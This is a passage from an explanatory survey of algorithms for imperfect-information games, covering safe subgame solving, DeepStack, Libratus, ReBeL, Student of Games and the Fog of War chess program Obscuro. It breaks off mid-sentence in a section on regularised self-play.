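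Subgame solving means computing a finer strategy during play for the part of the game the players have reached. The obvious method, which works out the opponent's range by assuming they have followed a precomputed strategy so far, can be exploited. In Coin Toss, suppose the owner's precomputed strategy is to play 75% of Heads and 50% of Tails. Heads then makes up 60% of the coins in play, so a guesser who assumes the owner is following that strategy will always say Heads. An owner who expects this can sell every Heads and play every Tails, making 75 cents on average.

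Ganzfried and Sandholm had shown that solving the end of a game in this way can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games. Brown and Sandholm call the method "unsafe" and compared it with their own on shortened versions of no-limit hold'em:

| Game | Card groups | Precomputed strategy alone (mbb) | Unsafe solving (mbb) | Their method (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two betting rounds | 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
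| Two betting rounds | 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 9.8 |
| Three betting rounds | 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving usually worked well. In a smaller two-round game with 30,000 groups, it left only a quarter as much exploitability as the paper's own method. But it failed badly in the larger two-round game with the same number of groups, even though the precomputed strategy for that game was the least exploitable of the three in the table.

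### Solving a subgame safely

Safe methods don't assume that the opponent has followed the precomputed strategy. They solve a modified subgame in which the opponent, after seeing their own cards, can either play on or take a fixed payoff. In the basic version, this payoff is the most the opponent could have earned with that hand against the precomputed strategy. The opponent would play on with any hand that earned them more against the new strategy, so the solver looks for a strategy that doesn't let them earn more with any hand than before.

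This rule is stricter than necessary. Suppose the guesser's old strategy in Coin Toss let the owner earn nothing by playing Heads and 50 cents by playing Tails. If the new strategy must not make playing Heads more profitable, the guesser has to say Heads at least half the time. But an owner who plays Heads gives up the 50 cents from selling the coin, so the guesser can safely let the owner earn up to 50 cents by playing it. The guesser can then say Heads only 25% of the time and earn more against Tails. The same applies to a two and a seven of different suits, considered the worst starting hand in two-player hold'em. A player should fold it at once, so a strategy can let the hand earn slightly more later without making it worth playing.

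Brown and Sandholm also replaced the maximum payoffs with estimates of what each hand would earn if both sides played well. Even a poor abstract strategy can give good estimates. In one shortened game, the second player wins 37 mbb in equilibrium. An abstraction with 0.02% of the game's size gave an estimate of 35, although its strategy for the first player could lose 112 to a best response. With estimates, a new strategy can in theory be more exploitable than the old one, but the error in the estimates limits how much. Older methods strictly guarantee against this increase, but in the two-round game with 30,000 groups they left exploitability at about 20 mbb or more, twice as much as Brown and Sandholm's method did.

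### DeepStack

DeepStack computes a new strategy each time it has to act instead of storing one for the whole game. Between decisions it keeps its own range and a list of what the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand. That list provides the fixed payoffs for safe subgame solving.

To choose an action, DeepStack builds a tree of possible continuations up to the end of the current betting round. The tree includes folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. A neural network takes the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges at the end of the tree, and estimates the value of every hand each player could hold. The ranges change with every CFR iteration, so DeepStack must rerun the network each time. It then picks an action at random according to the computed probabilities, updates both lists and discards the strategy.

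DeepStack limits how far ahead it looks, which reduces the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces it further to about 10⁷, which a single graphics card can solve in under five seconds. DeepStack doesn't have to round an opponent's unusual bet to a familiar size, because each calculation starts from the actual pot. It still groups hands into 1,000 clusters for its neural network, but it chooses actions using the exact cards. Moravčík and colleagues proved that DeepStack's exploitability becomes small if the network is accurate and CFR runs long enough. The proof doesn't cover the version that played, because that version left out most legal bets.

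In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. The organisers asked each to play 3,000 games within four weeks and offered prizes to the top three. The professionals played 44,852 games in total, and DeepStack won by an average of 492 mbb. Only eleven finished, and DeepStack beat them by an estimated 394 mbb on average. The result was statistically significant against all but one. Local best response, which had won thousands of mbb from the older programs, lost more than 350 to DeepStack. This result doesn't rule out weaknesses that a better opponent could find.

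### Libratus

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) criticise DeepStack's evidence because the program's opponents did not specialise in two-player no-limit poker and nobody had shown that it could beat the best earlier programs. Their program, Libratus, combines an abstraction with subgame solving.

Libratus first computes a strategy, called the blueprint, for an abstract version of the whole game. The blueprint doesn't group cards in the first two betting rounds. In the third, it merges 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth, 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. All hands in a group share one strategy, which is a compromise if those hands should be played differently. In the last two rounds, Libratus uses this rough strategy only to estimate what each hand is worth, rather than playing it.

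From the third round on, or earlier if little of the game remained, Libratus solved the rest of the game, treating every hand separately. If the opponent made a bet that wasn't in its abstraction, it solved a new subgame that included the bet. In a small test game, exploitability was 119 mbb with this method and 1,465 mbb with rounding the bet to a size in the abstraction. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that Libratus could not solve subgames from the start because each one ran to the end of the game, which would have taken too much computation. In the early rounds it usually followed the blueprint and rounded bets that weren't in the abstraction.

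Libratus repaired some of these gaps overnight during its match against professionals. It picked out first-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often that day and that were far from the sizes in the blueprint. It then computed near-equilibrium responses to them and added the ones that were ready by morning. For the most part, Libratus used its opponents' bets to find where the blueprint needed more detail, not to model their mistakes.

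Subgame solving improved Libratus's results against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition. Libratus lost by 8 ± 15 mbb when it used its blueprint alone, and won by 63 ± 28 mbb when it added subgame solving.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. They shared $200,000, of which $120,000 depended on how well each did compared with the others. Libratus won by 147 mbb and beat all four individually. It needed far more hardware than DeepStack. Libratus used the Bridges supercomputer both to work out its strategy and to play, according to PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017).

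### Short games and exact rules

The rules of poker give every payoff and the probability of every card, so a computer can make up a position and solve it. Neither of the no-limit programs, DeepStack and Libratus, learned from human games. DeepStack's designers generated ten million situations after the turn, with random cards, pots and ranges, solved them, and trained one network on the solutions. They then used that network to help solve a million situations after the flop, and trained another on those. Hold'em has so few rounds that two main networks were enough for DeepStack, and Libratus could solve the last two rounds to the end of the game.

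Known probabilities also make it easier to measure results. Luck affects no-limit poker so much that even 80,000 games may not show which player is better. Moravčík and colleagues used a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from the cards and from DeepStack's own random choices, and subtracts it. This reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which improves precision as much as playing about 44 times as many games. AIVAT requires the probability of each card and of each action DeepStack could have taken.

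Exact exploitability is still impractical to compute in no-limit hold'em. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) describes a program that trains for four days and uses no card groups, fixed set of bet sizes or subgame solving. Its designers evaluated it with local best response and matches against Slumbot instead of exact exploitability.

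## Does the method work in other bluffing games?

CFR should work in any finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, provided that a program can traverse the game tree enough times. Its convergence proof doesn't depend on cards or bets. Researchers have tried it in three games besides poker: Liar's Dice, which is the closest of the three to poker; Scotland Yard, a pursuit game in which one side moves in secret; and Monopoly Deal, in which players keep drawing new cards.

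### Liar's Dice

In Liar's Dice, two players roll their dice in secret and take turns bidding on how many of their combined dice show a given face. Each bid must name more dice than the last one, or the same number with a higher face. Instead of bidding, a player can challenge the previous bid, and wins if it was false but loses if it was true. Dice showing the highest face count towards every bid.

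Suppose each player has one six-sided die and sixes are wild. A player who rolled a five can bid "one five" without fearing a challenge. A player who rolled a two can make the same bid as a bluff, but it is true only if the other die shows a five or a six, which happens one time in three. The opponent hears the same bid in both cases, just as a player who bets in Kuhn poker may hold the Jack or the King.

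This version has six private rolls and twelve possible bids. Each bid must be higher than the last, so any set of bids can be made in only one order. That gives 2¹² = 4,096 bidding histories, including the empty one at the start. Each history can occur with any of the six rolls, which makes 24,576 information sets. The game tree has 294,883 nodes, few enough to visit in every iteration. *GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim, 2024) ran ordinary CFR on the whole tree for 1,000 iterations as a speed test.

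Liar's Dice suits CFR because only the rolls are private, a program can easily list them, and the bidding has to end. Unlike poker hands, the rolls have no fixed ranking, since whether a five is better than a four depends on which number the bid is about. A program therefore can't save time by sorting the rolls by strength, but there are only 36 pairs of rolls, so it can check them all.

Adding dice makes the game grow quickly, mostly because it adds possible bids. With five dice each, a player has 252 different rolls, far fewer than the 1,326 hands in hold'em. But the 60 possible bids allow 2⁶⁰ bidding histories, which makes about 3 × 10²⁰ information sets. That is almost a million times as many as in limit hold'em, and far too many for a table of regrets.

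### ReBeL: making the ranges part of the position

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBeL, a program that needs no such table. The paper explains the idea with an imaginary referee. Two players each receive one of 52 cards, which only the referee can see. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities announced for the card the player actually holds. Everyone can then work out how that action changes the probability that the player holds each card.

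In this version, both players have the same information, as in chess. A position consists of the public events plus 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, three for each card. The best strategies are the same as in the ordinary game, as long as both players know each other's strategies. Brown and colleagues call such a position a public belief state. Unlike an ordinary poker position, it has a definite value, because it includes both players' ranges.

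It also makes most of the history unnecessary. For Liar's Dice, ReBeL's neural network receives only the last bid, whose turn it is and the probability of each roll for each player. Earlier bids matter only through their effect on those probabilities.

Trying out moves that consist of 156 probabilities would be hopeless, so ReBeL goes back to the ordinary game and uses CFR to choose its strategy. It trains by playing against itself:

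1. From the current position, ReBeL builds a tree of possible continuations. The tree covers two moves in Liar's Dice and the rest of the betting round in poker.
2. It runs CFR on this tree. At the bottom, as in DeepStack, the network makes a new estimate in every iteration of what each private roll or hand is worth.
3. ReBeL averages the resulting values for the starting position and stores them as a training example for the network.
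4. It picks one of the CFR iterations at random and follows that iteration's strategy to a position at the bottom of the tree. One player makes a random move a quarter of the time, so that ReBeL also sees unusual positions. It then starts again from the new position, until the game ends.

At first the network's estimates are worthless. But near the end of a game the tree reaches actual results, so the network learns the values of late positions first and can then use them to learn the values of earlier ones.

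DeepStack's designers used their knowledge of poker to make its random training situations more realistic. Brown and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters in a shortened version of no-limit hold'em with betting only in the last two rounds. A network trained on purely random ranges learned nothing useful. ReBeL, which trained through self-play, became about as hard to exploit as the strategy produced by 125 iterations of CFR on the whole shortened game.

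### Playing against someone who doesn't announce a strategy

A real opponent doesn't announce probabilities, so ReBeL doesn't have access to the true ranges. Assuming that the opponent follows ReBeL's own solution would be unsafe, as in Coin Toss, even if that solution is almost exact. In one version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, any win or loss involving Scissors counts double, and the equilibrium is to play Rock and Paper 40% of the time each and Scissors 20%. Suppose CFR's solution for the first player is slightly off, with Rock at 40.01% and Paper at 39.99%. Always playing Paper is then a best response. If the program plays that way, an opponent who knows how it works can play Scissors and win two points every time.

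DeepStack and Libratus guarded against this by adding fixed payoffs to the subgame. ReBeL instead picks a random CFR iteration and assumes both players follow that iteration's strategy. Strategies swing around the equilibrium from one iteration to the next, so ReBeL's replies vary too. Brown and colleagues proved that ReBeL's play, averaged over these random picks, is close to an equilibrium if its network is accurate.

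They measured exploitability in small versions of Liar's Dice, using 1,024 CFR iterations both for the whole game and for each of ReBeL's searches:

| Dice per player | CFR on the whole game | ReBeL |
|---|---|---|
| One with five faces | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| One with six faces | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Two with three faces | 0.002 | 0.017 |

If a win is worth one point and a loss minus one, 0.024 means that a perfect opponent would win about 1.2 more games in a hundred than it would against perfect play. ReBeL's figures are upper limits, but ordinary CFR is clearly the better choice where a table fits in memory. All of these versions were small enough for a table, so the evidence that ReBeL can handle large games comes from poker.

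In two-player no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb per hand and Baby Tartanian8 by 9. It also played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had lost the least of Libratus's four opponents, and won by 165 mbb per hand with a standard error of 69. This is good evidence that ReBeL was better than Kim, but he is only one player. ReBeL never took more than five seconds over a decision. It used no card groups, but its designers did limit it to a small set of bet sizes. Generating its training games took 90 machines with eight GPUs each, while Liar's Dice needed one GPU for training and 60 processor threads to generate the games.

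### Student of Games: growing the tree during the search

ReBeL builds its whole tree before it starts CFR. In a longer game, a program may need to look far ahead along a few promising lines and ignore the rest. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that can do this and plays poker, Scotland Yard, chess and Go.

The search method, growing-tree CFR, starts with the current position and the positions one move later, then alternates between two steps. It first updates the regrets throughout the tree, using a neural network to estimate values at the bottom. It then plays out a line of moves from the current position, starting from a private state drawn from the ranges, until it reaches a position outside the tree and adds it. To choose these moves, it gives equal weight to CFR's average strategy so far and a rule from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for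 chess, Go and shogi. The rule favours moves that look good or that the search has rarely tried.

In games with hidden information, the search adds every possible next move, because the best strategy may have to choose randomly among several, whereas in chess and Go it adds only the most promising one, because one good move is enough. Schmid and colleagues proved that growing the tree in this way doesn't slow CFR's guaranteed rate of convergence. Errors in the network's estimates still limit how close the method can get to an equilibrium.

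### Scotland Yard

In Scotland Yard, detectives chase a fugitive called Mr X around a map of London with 199 stations. They see where he is only in certain rounds, but they always see whether he took a taxi, a bus or the underground. They have 24 rounds to catch him. Student of Games treats the detectives as one player, which makes the game two-player and zero-sum.

In poker, only the deal is hidden, but in Scotland Yard, Mr X chooses what to hide with every move, which complicates subgame solving. At each turn, DeepStack could take the opponent's fixed payoffs from the tree it had built a turn earlier. In games other than poker, the current position may not be in that tree. Student of Games therefore goes back to the nearest earlier position that was in the tree, adds the line of play from there to the present, and solves the game from that earlier position.

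Its opponent was PimBot, then the strongest Scotland Yard program. PimBot picks possible locations for Mr X, searches as if each were correct, and combines the results. This kind of search is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Schmid and colleagues tested a similar method in Leduc hold'em, and the best version they tested could be exploited for 0.465 chips per hand.

Student of Games won 55% of 2,000 games of Scotland Yard against PimBot, although it ran only 400 simulated lines of play per search and PimBot ran ten million. The margin is too large to be luck, but it is hard to say how the program compares with human players. PimBot's record includes 34 wins in 50 games against the Nintendo DS version of the game, and Schmid and colleagues report no matches between Student of Games and expert players.

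### The price of generality

In poker, Student of Games beat Slumbot by only 7 mbb per hand over 3.1 million hands. ReBeL had won by 45 and Supremus, an improved version of DeepStack, by 176, though the three programs may have faced different versions of Slumbot. Student of Games could also use only one bet size in each hand, chosen at random between half the pot and the whole pot.

The table shows its results in chess and Go as Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another. The weakest program in each tournament is rated zero, so the chess ratings can't be compared with the Go ratings.

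| Program | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 592 | 3,139 |
| Student of Games | 420 | 1,970 |
| Best other program tested | 530 (Stockfish 8) | 869 (Pachi) |

Given the gap in chess, AlphaZero would score about 73% against Student of Games. In Go, Student of Games won only two of 400 games against AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero used only half as many simulations as its best version. Schmid and colleagues still put their program at the level of a top amateur or perhaps a professional.

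They suggest that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when nothing is hidden. Each of its simulations follows one line through the tree, while every CFR update goes through the whole tree. Each update therefore takes more work as the tree grows, and doubling the number of iterations roughly quadruples the running time. CFR's extra work lets a program mix its actions in the right proportions, which chess and Go players don't need to do.

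### Monopoly Deal

*Monopoly Deal* (Wolf, 2025) tests CFR on a card game in which players collect sets of properties and charge each other rent. A player who owes rent may have to hand over several cards, one after another, or can cancel the demand with a Just Say No card. Wolf was interested in how one player's move forces the other to make a series of moves before play continues. This pattern needs no change to CFR, since game trees don't require players to alternate.

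Wolf simplified the rules a great deal. The two players use 83 cards with three colours of property, and need two complete sets to win. Wolf removed most of the special action cards and the limit on hand size, and players can't answer one Just Say No with another. Even so, the nine kinds of card allow 1,278 different opening hands, nearly as many as in hold'em. Once a player has drawn two more cards, there are 6,270 possible hands.

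The program avoids this problem by distinguishing situations only by which types of action are available, such as starting a property set or collecting rent, and how many turns the player has taken in a row. This leaves about a hundred information sets. A player who is one card from winning can be in the same information set as a player who is far behind.

After 1,000 games of self-play, which took 19 minutes on an ordinary Apple computer, the program won nearly every game against random play and about 75% of games against a simple fixed strategy. Each test had only 20 games, so a 75% result could easily be off by ten percentage points.

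Wolf's evidence for convergence is much weaker than the evidence for Liar's Dice. The program leaves out the opponents' probabilities when it calculates regrets, rules out passing whenever playing a card has positive regret, and averages only its last ten strategies. CFR's convergence proof doesn't cover any of these changes. Regret fell during training, but only within the hundred merged information sets, and Wolf did not measure exploitability in the actual game. The experiment shows that a very crude version of CFR can learn sensible habits in Monopoly Deal, but not that CFR can come close to solving even the reduced game.

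### Longer games and more private states

Liar's Dice and Scotland Yard suggest that CFR doesn't need a fixed order of hands, or even public moves. Length is more of a concern, because a program that solves a new subgame at every turn can add a little error each time. For Student of Games, Schmid and colleagues proved that

exploitability ≤ (5*D* + 2) × (*F*ε + *NU*√(*A*/*T*)),

where *D* is the number of times the program solves a new subgame after the first. Inside the second bracket, *F*ε is the network's error ε multiplied by the number of positions at the bottom of the tree. The other term is the usual limit for CFR, which shrinks as the number of iterations *T* grows. With four new subgames, as in a short poker hand, the multiplier is 22. With 24, one for each round of Scotland Yard, it is 122. This is a worst case, and the win over PimBot suggests that errors add up more slowly in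 practice. But Schmid and colleagues could calculate exploitability only on a tiny map with two detectives and five rounds.

The number of private states is a harder limit. ReBeL and Student of Games both need a probability for every private state consistent with what the players have seen. That is 12 probabilities in Liar's Dice with one six-sided die per player, and 2,652 in hold'em. Scotland Yard needs only 200, because the detectives' positions are public, so it tests CFR on a longer game but not on one with more private states. A second fugitive moving in secret would raise the number of possible combinations of hiding places from 199 to almost 40,000, and each further fugitive would multiply it by nearly 200. Brown and colleagues say that ReBeL's approach is intractable for Recon Chess, in which players can't see most of what their opponent does.

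## What happens when there are too many possibilities to list?

Programs like ReBeL and Student of Games need a list of private states, and in some games that list is too long for any computer. One such game is Fog of War chess, also known as dark chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that uses CFR in this game without making the full list. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4, although its main shortcut does not guarantee that its play stays close to an equilibrium.

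### A chain of "I know that you know"

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small game. Chance picks a number, say from 1 to 100. The first player learns which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on contains it, or that it is 1 or 100. The second player learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains it. Both then choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, the first player wins the number in points from the second. If both choose tails, the first player wins 100 minus the number. If their choices differ, neither wins anything.

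Suppose the number is 50. The first player knows that it is 50 or 51, and the second knows that it is 49 or 50, so both know that it isn't 53. But the first player has to allow for 51, and if the number were 51, the second player would be considering 51 and 52. If it were 52, the first player would be considering 52 and 53. Each further step of "you may think that I think" adds another number, until the chain reaches 1 and 100.

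The common-knowledge set is the smallest set of situations that everyone knows contains the true one, that everyone knows everyone knows contains it, and so on. Here it contains all 100 numbers, even though neither player ever considers more than two of them possible.

Standard subgame solving has to cover the whole set. The first player's best choice at 50–51 depends on what the second player does at 49–50 and 51–52, which in turn depends on what the first player does at 48–49 and 52–53, and so on. Kubíček and Lisý (2025) give a poker example in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*. If a program with two Kings considers only situations in which it holds them, the opponent in its calculations responds as if the Kings were face up.

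### From 1.6 million to 10¹⁸

In two-player hold'em, the common-knowledge set contains every way of dealing the two hands. There are 1,326 × 1,225 of these, or about 1.6 million, and fewer once shared cards appear. A player with two Kings has 1,225 opposing hands to consider, and an opponent with any one of those would also have 1,225 to consider, so two steps of reasoning already cover 92% of the set. A program can easily hold the whole set in memory.

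Fog of War chess has no cards to deal, but players hide information from each other with every move. To show how large the sets can get, Zhang and Sandholm imagine that all sixteen pawns have advanced until they block each other, and that each side has its other eight pieces somewhere on its first three ranks. Each side can arrange those pieces in about 2 × 10⁹ ways, so its opponent has that many positions to consider. The common-knowledge set contains every combination of the two sides' arrangements, about 4 × 10¹⁸.

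Players rarely face that much uncertainty, because they try to find out what their opponent is doing. In a sample of 1,000 games, Obscuro had an average of 17,264 possible positions to consider, only about 14 times the number of possible opposing hands in hold'em.

Two positions can be connected by a very long chain even when each side has made only two moves. In one position, White has brought out both knights and Black has advanced two pawns. In another, White has moved one knight and a rook's pawn, and Black has moved a pawn and the queen. In both, White can see the two pieces that Black has moved, and so knows the whole position. Yet the two positions are connected by a chain of nine links, each a pair of positions that one of the players could not tell apart. A computer search found no shorter chain. If the game is in the first position, everyone knows that everyone knows, eight times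 over, that it isn't in the second, but a ninth repetition makes the statement false.

A program that needs the common-knowledge set has to trace all such chains before it can start searching. *Revisiting Game Representations* (2021) predicted that CFR would probably be too slow for hidden-information chess because the players share so few observations.

### How Obscuro chooses a move

Obscuro has no precomputed strategy. On each turn it does the following:

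1. It updates a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. The list usually has no more than a million entries.
2. It selects a few hundred of them to analyse. Some are already in the search tree from its previous turn. If there are fewer than 256, it adds others at random, and assumes that in those the opponent knows the exact position.
3. It drops any part of the old tree that, as far as it can tell, the opponent has already ruled out.
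4. It looks for an equilibrium of what remains using predictive CFR+, the variant that forecasts the next regret.
5. It adds new positions to the tree and goes back to step 4, until its time runs out.
6. It picks a move, with a strict limit on how much it randomises.

The third step makes the search feasible. In the number game, a first player who knows that the number is 50 or 51 would keep 49, 50, 51 and 52 and drop the other 96. The numbers 49 and 52 have to stay because the second player may still think they are possible. A bluff works the same way, because a player who has moved the queen away can benefit if the opponent believes it is still defending a bishop.

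The 2021 program used an earlier form of this idea, knowledge-limited subgame solving. It also accounted for situations like 49 and 52, but kept its own strategy there fixed from the previous calculation. Obscuro recalculates that strategy together with everything else, which lets it plan bluffs further ahead.

Obscuro grows its tree much as Student of Games does, except that only one player explores at a time while the other follows the current strategy. It can therefore ignore positions that neither player would choose to reach. The chess engine Stockfish estimates the value of each new position as if both players could see the board. With five seconds per move, the tree reaches about a million nodes and extends nearly eleven half-moves ahead.

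Obscuro plays from CFR's latest strategy instead of the average. Within the search tree, the gap between that strategy and an equilibrium was typically worth about half a pawn. Obscuro randomises among at most three moves, and only when its strategy seems to secure at least the result estimated before the turn. The less likely moves must also have had a positive probability throughout the second half of the search. Otherwise, Obscuro plays the most likely move.

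Some randomness is essential, because an opponent who can predict a player's moves is effectively playing ordinary chess. Suppose White advances the c-pawn two squares and Black replies with the d-pawn. White can then move the queen to a4, where it attacks the king unseen along a diagonal, or bring out a knight to attack the pawn. No reply protects both the king and the pawn, so White can gain almost a pawn on average by usually moving the knight and occasionally the queen. When Obscuro played against itself, Black sometimes lost the king on White's third move. Zhang and Sandholm think such losses are probably part of optimal play, because always guarding the king would put Black at too great a disadvantage.

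### Results

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. It then played 117 fast games against people rated 1450 to 2006 on chess.com. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 games because of disconnections, early departures or deliberate losses, and Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100.

Obscuro's last opponent was rated 2318 and ranked first on the site's list for fast Fog of War games in August 2024. They played ten games on each of two days, so the human player had a night to study the first ten. Equal players would produce a margin as wide as Obscuro's 16–4 only about 1.2% of the time. This is strong evidence that Obscuro was better than one expert at one speed of play, but twenty games are too few to measure its advantage precisely. The 2021 program had lost 9–1 to the top player at the time. Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core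 processor, whereas Libratus had needed a supercomputer.

Zhang and Sandholm wrote that Fog of War chess had more hidden information than any other turn-based zero-sum game in which a program had surpassed people. A program has since surpassed people at Stratego, which has more hidden information.

They also ran matches between Obscuro and versions of it with one feature changed:

| Change | Full version's score |
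|---|---|
| Simple count of pieces and visible squares instead of Stockfish's evaluation | 81.9% |
| Looser limits on randomising | 70.2% |
| Own strategy frozen in positions it has ruled out | 58.0% |
| Both players explore while the tree grows | 53.3% |

Stockfish's evaluation makes the biggest difference, but the search is also valuable by itself. With the simple count, Obscuro still scored 55.0% against the 2021 program, which used Stockfish. The gain from limiting randomness is more surprising, since it makes a player easier to predict. But the search stops long before it reaches an exact equilibrium, so its strategy includes some moves only because the probabilities are still fluctuating. Removing those moves apparently helps more than the added predictability hurts, at least against a copy of the program that isn't trying to exploit it.

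More thinking time helps, with diminishing returns. Doubling it from a sixteenth of a second to an eighth gave a score of 56.4% against the version with half the time, while doubling it from eight seconds to sixteen gave 52.3%.

### When dropping positions goes wrong

Knowledge-limited solving can ruin a good strategy. In one of the 2021 paper's examples, chance picks a number and tells only the first player. Both players then choose heads or tails, and the second player wins if their choices match. The number doesn't affect the payoffs. Suppose there are 100 numbers and the first player's precomputed strategy is to choose heads 52% of the time whatever the number, which is close to perfect. When the number is 37, the program recalculates its choice for 37 and keeps its strategy for the other 99 fixed. Because that strategy chooses heads slightly too often, the program compensates by choosing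 tails for 37. It would do the same for any other number, so it always chooses tails, and an opponent who also always chooses tails wins every time.

Obscuro's version would avoid this mistake. The second player can't rule out any of the numbers, so Obscuro would keep all 100 and recalculate them together. It can still go wrong in other games, because a position it drops may affect the decision through a longer chain.

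In practice the damage seems to be rare. Zhang and Sandholm applied the 2021 method at every decision in small games, starting from deliberately weak strategies, and exploitability fell in nine of ten tests. In Liar's Dice with five-sided dice, for example, it fell from 0.181 to 0.125, with payoffs ranging from −1 to 1. It rose only in the number game with overlapping pairs, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. These games are all far smaller than Fog of War chess, in which nobody can calculate exploitability.

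Obscuro must also keep every possible position in memory, which would fail in a game where one player's uncertainty is much greater. It relies on Stockfish, whose estimates don't account for what the players believe. This works in Fog of War chess because the number of pieces each side has left usually matters more than who knows what. In a game without such an engine, a program would have to learn its own evaluation, and Zhang and Sandholm suggest using reinforcement learning.

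### Does the cost depend on how much is hidden?

The number game hides very little from either player, yet its common-knowledge set is the entire game. The table compares it with the other examples, all before any shared cards appear in hold'em:

| Game | Situations one player has to consider | Common-knowledge set |
|---|---|---|
| Number game with overlapping pairs | at most 2 | 100 |
| Two-player hold'em | 1,225 | 1.6 × 10⁶ |
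| Six-player hold'em | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fog of War chess with blocked pawns | 2 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

The size of the common-knowledge set is a better guide to how much computation standard subgame solving needs than the amount of information each player is missing. But six-player hold'em has a common-knowledge set nearly as large as the one in the chess example, and Pluribus could still solve subgames in it. Poker hands are almost independent, since the only restriction is that two players can't hold the same card. A program can therefore keep a probability for each of a player's 1,326 possible hands, fewer than 8,000 in total, instead of one for every combination of all six players' hands. According to Zhang and Sandholm, Pluribus would not have been feasible without shortcuts specific to poker. In Fog of War chess, what White sees usually depends on where Black's pieces are, which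 makes it much harder to treat the two sides separately.

Reconnaissance Blind Chess, which Brown and colleagues considered intractable for ReBeL, shows how hard it can be to track beliefs about beliefs. Before each move, a player looks at a three-by-three region of the board, and the opponent doesn't find out which one. Gardner, Perrotta and colleagues (2023), in *The Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess Tournament of NeurIPS 2022*, report that several of the 18 competing programs, including the winner, tracked every possible arrangement of the pieces. Tracking what the opponent may have seen is much harder, because the number of possible sequences of looks grows exponentially with the number of turns. The researchers therefore consider even knowledge-limited solving impractical in its basic form. The winner chose the moves with the best expected outcome for the current turn. Marmot, which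 used a sampled form of CFR without CFR's guarantees, came seventh.

The amount of hidden information can be a problem by itself. In Oh Hell, a card game in which players bid on how many tricks they will win, more than 10⁶¹ histories can fit what everyone has seen. Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023) proved in *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* that in some games no efficient method can find even one such history, unless P = NP. But finding one is easy in trick-taking card games. Their program starts from one possible deal and repeatedly exchanges cards between players to produce others, favouring deals that fit the way people have played. In a reduced version of Oh Hell with 544,320 histories, 8,000 of these steps were enough to estimate a position's value well.

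Kubíček and Lisý instead trained a network to merge similar information sets, so that CFR handles only a limited number. Their program could search in games where the shared information left more than 10¹⁸ possible states, and won up to 80% of games against a trained program that didn't look ahead. It works only in games without chance events, and merging information sets can break perfect recall, as it does in poker abstractions.

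*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a program that uses a trained network to generate possible positions instead of listing them. In large games, extra computing time helped when the program sampled from all positions consistent with the public information, but seemed to make knowledge-limited solving worse. Obscuro improved with more time, so the problem may come from combining knowledge-limited solving with the program's learning method, which was not CFR.

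Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* that in a game with no public information, the standard subgame is the entire game. Their alternative considers only the player's current decision. The program simulates many continuations using a strategy it learned beforehand, then shifts its probabilities one step towards the actions that did better.

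## When does reinforcement learning without regret tables do better?

A program can also learn a bluffing game without storing regrets or tracking ranges. A neural network takes in what one player can see and outputs a probability for each legal action. The program plays against itself and adjusts the network to make actions that did better than expected more likely. Researchers call this a policy gradient method, where "policy" means strategy. It has produced superhuman programs for Stratego and Generals.io, two games with too many hidden possibilities to list. In its simplest form, though, it can cycle through the same strategies without settling on one.

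### Why plain self-play cycles

A program that mostly plays Rock will learn to play Paper against its own copy, then Scissors, then Rock again, even if it learns in smaller steps. Suppose it plays Rock 40% of the time and Paper and Scissors 30% each, and a win is worth one point. Against that strategy, Paper earns 0.1 points on average, Rock earns nothing and Scissors loses 0.1. If the program adds a tenth of each action's earnings to its probability, Rock stays at 40%, Paper rises to 31% and Scissors falls to 29%. After another step, Rock is at 39.8%, Paper at 32.1% and Scissors at 28.1%. Paper will soon rise past its equilibrium share of one third, and Scissors will later do the same.

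Each step is at right angles to the line between the current strategy and the equilibrium, so by Pythagoras' theorem it increases the distance between them. With step size η, each step multiplies the square of that distance by 1 + 3η². With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in 47 steps.

CFR's strategies can cycle too, but CFR keeps their average, which converges. Keeping this average is awkward with neural networks, because averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their strategies. Deep CFR therefore trains a second network to learn the average strategy.

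### Pulling play towards a reference

Another remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, suppose the reference is to play each action a third of the time. The penalty makes each step close a fraction ηλ of the gap, where λ is the penalty's strength. The square of the gap then changes by a factor of

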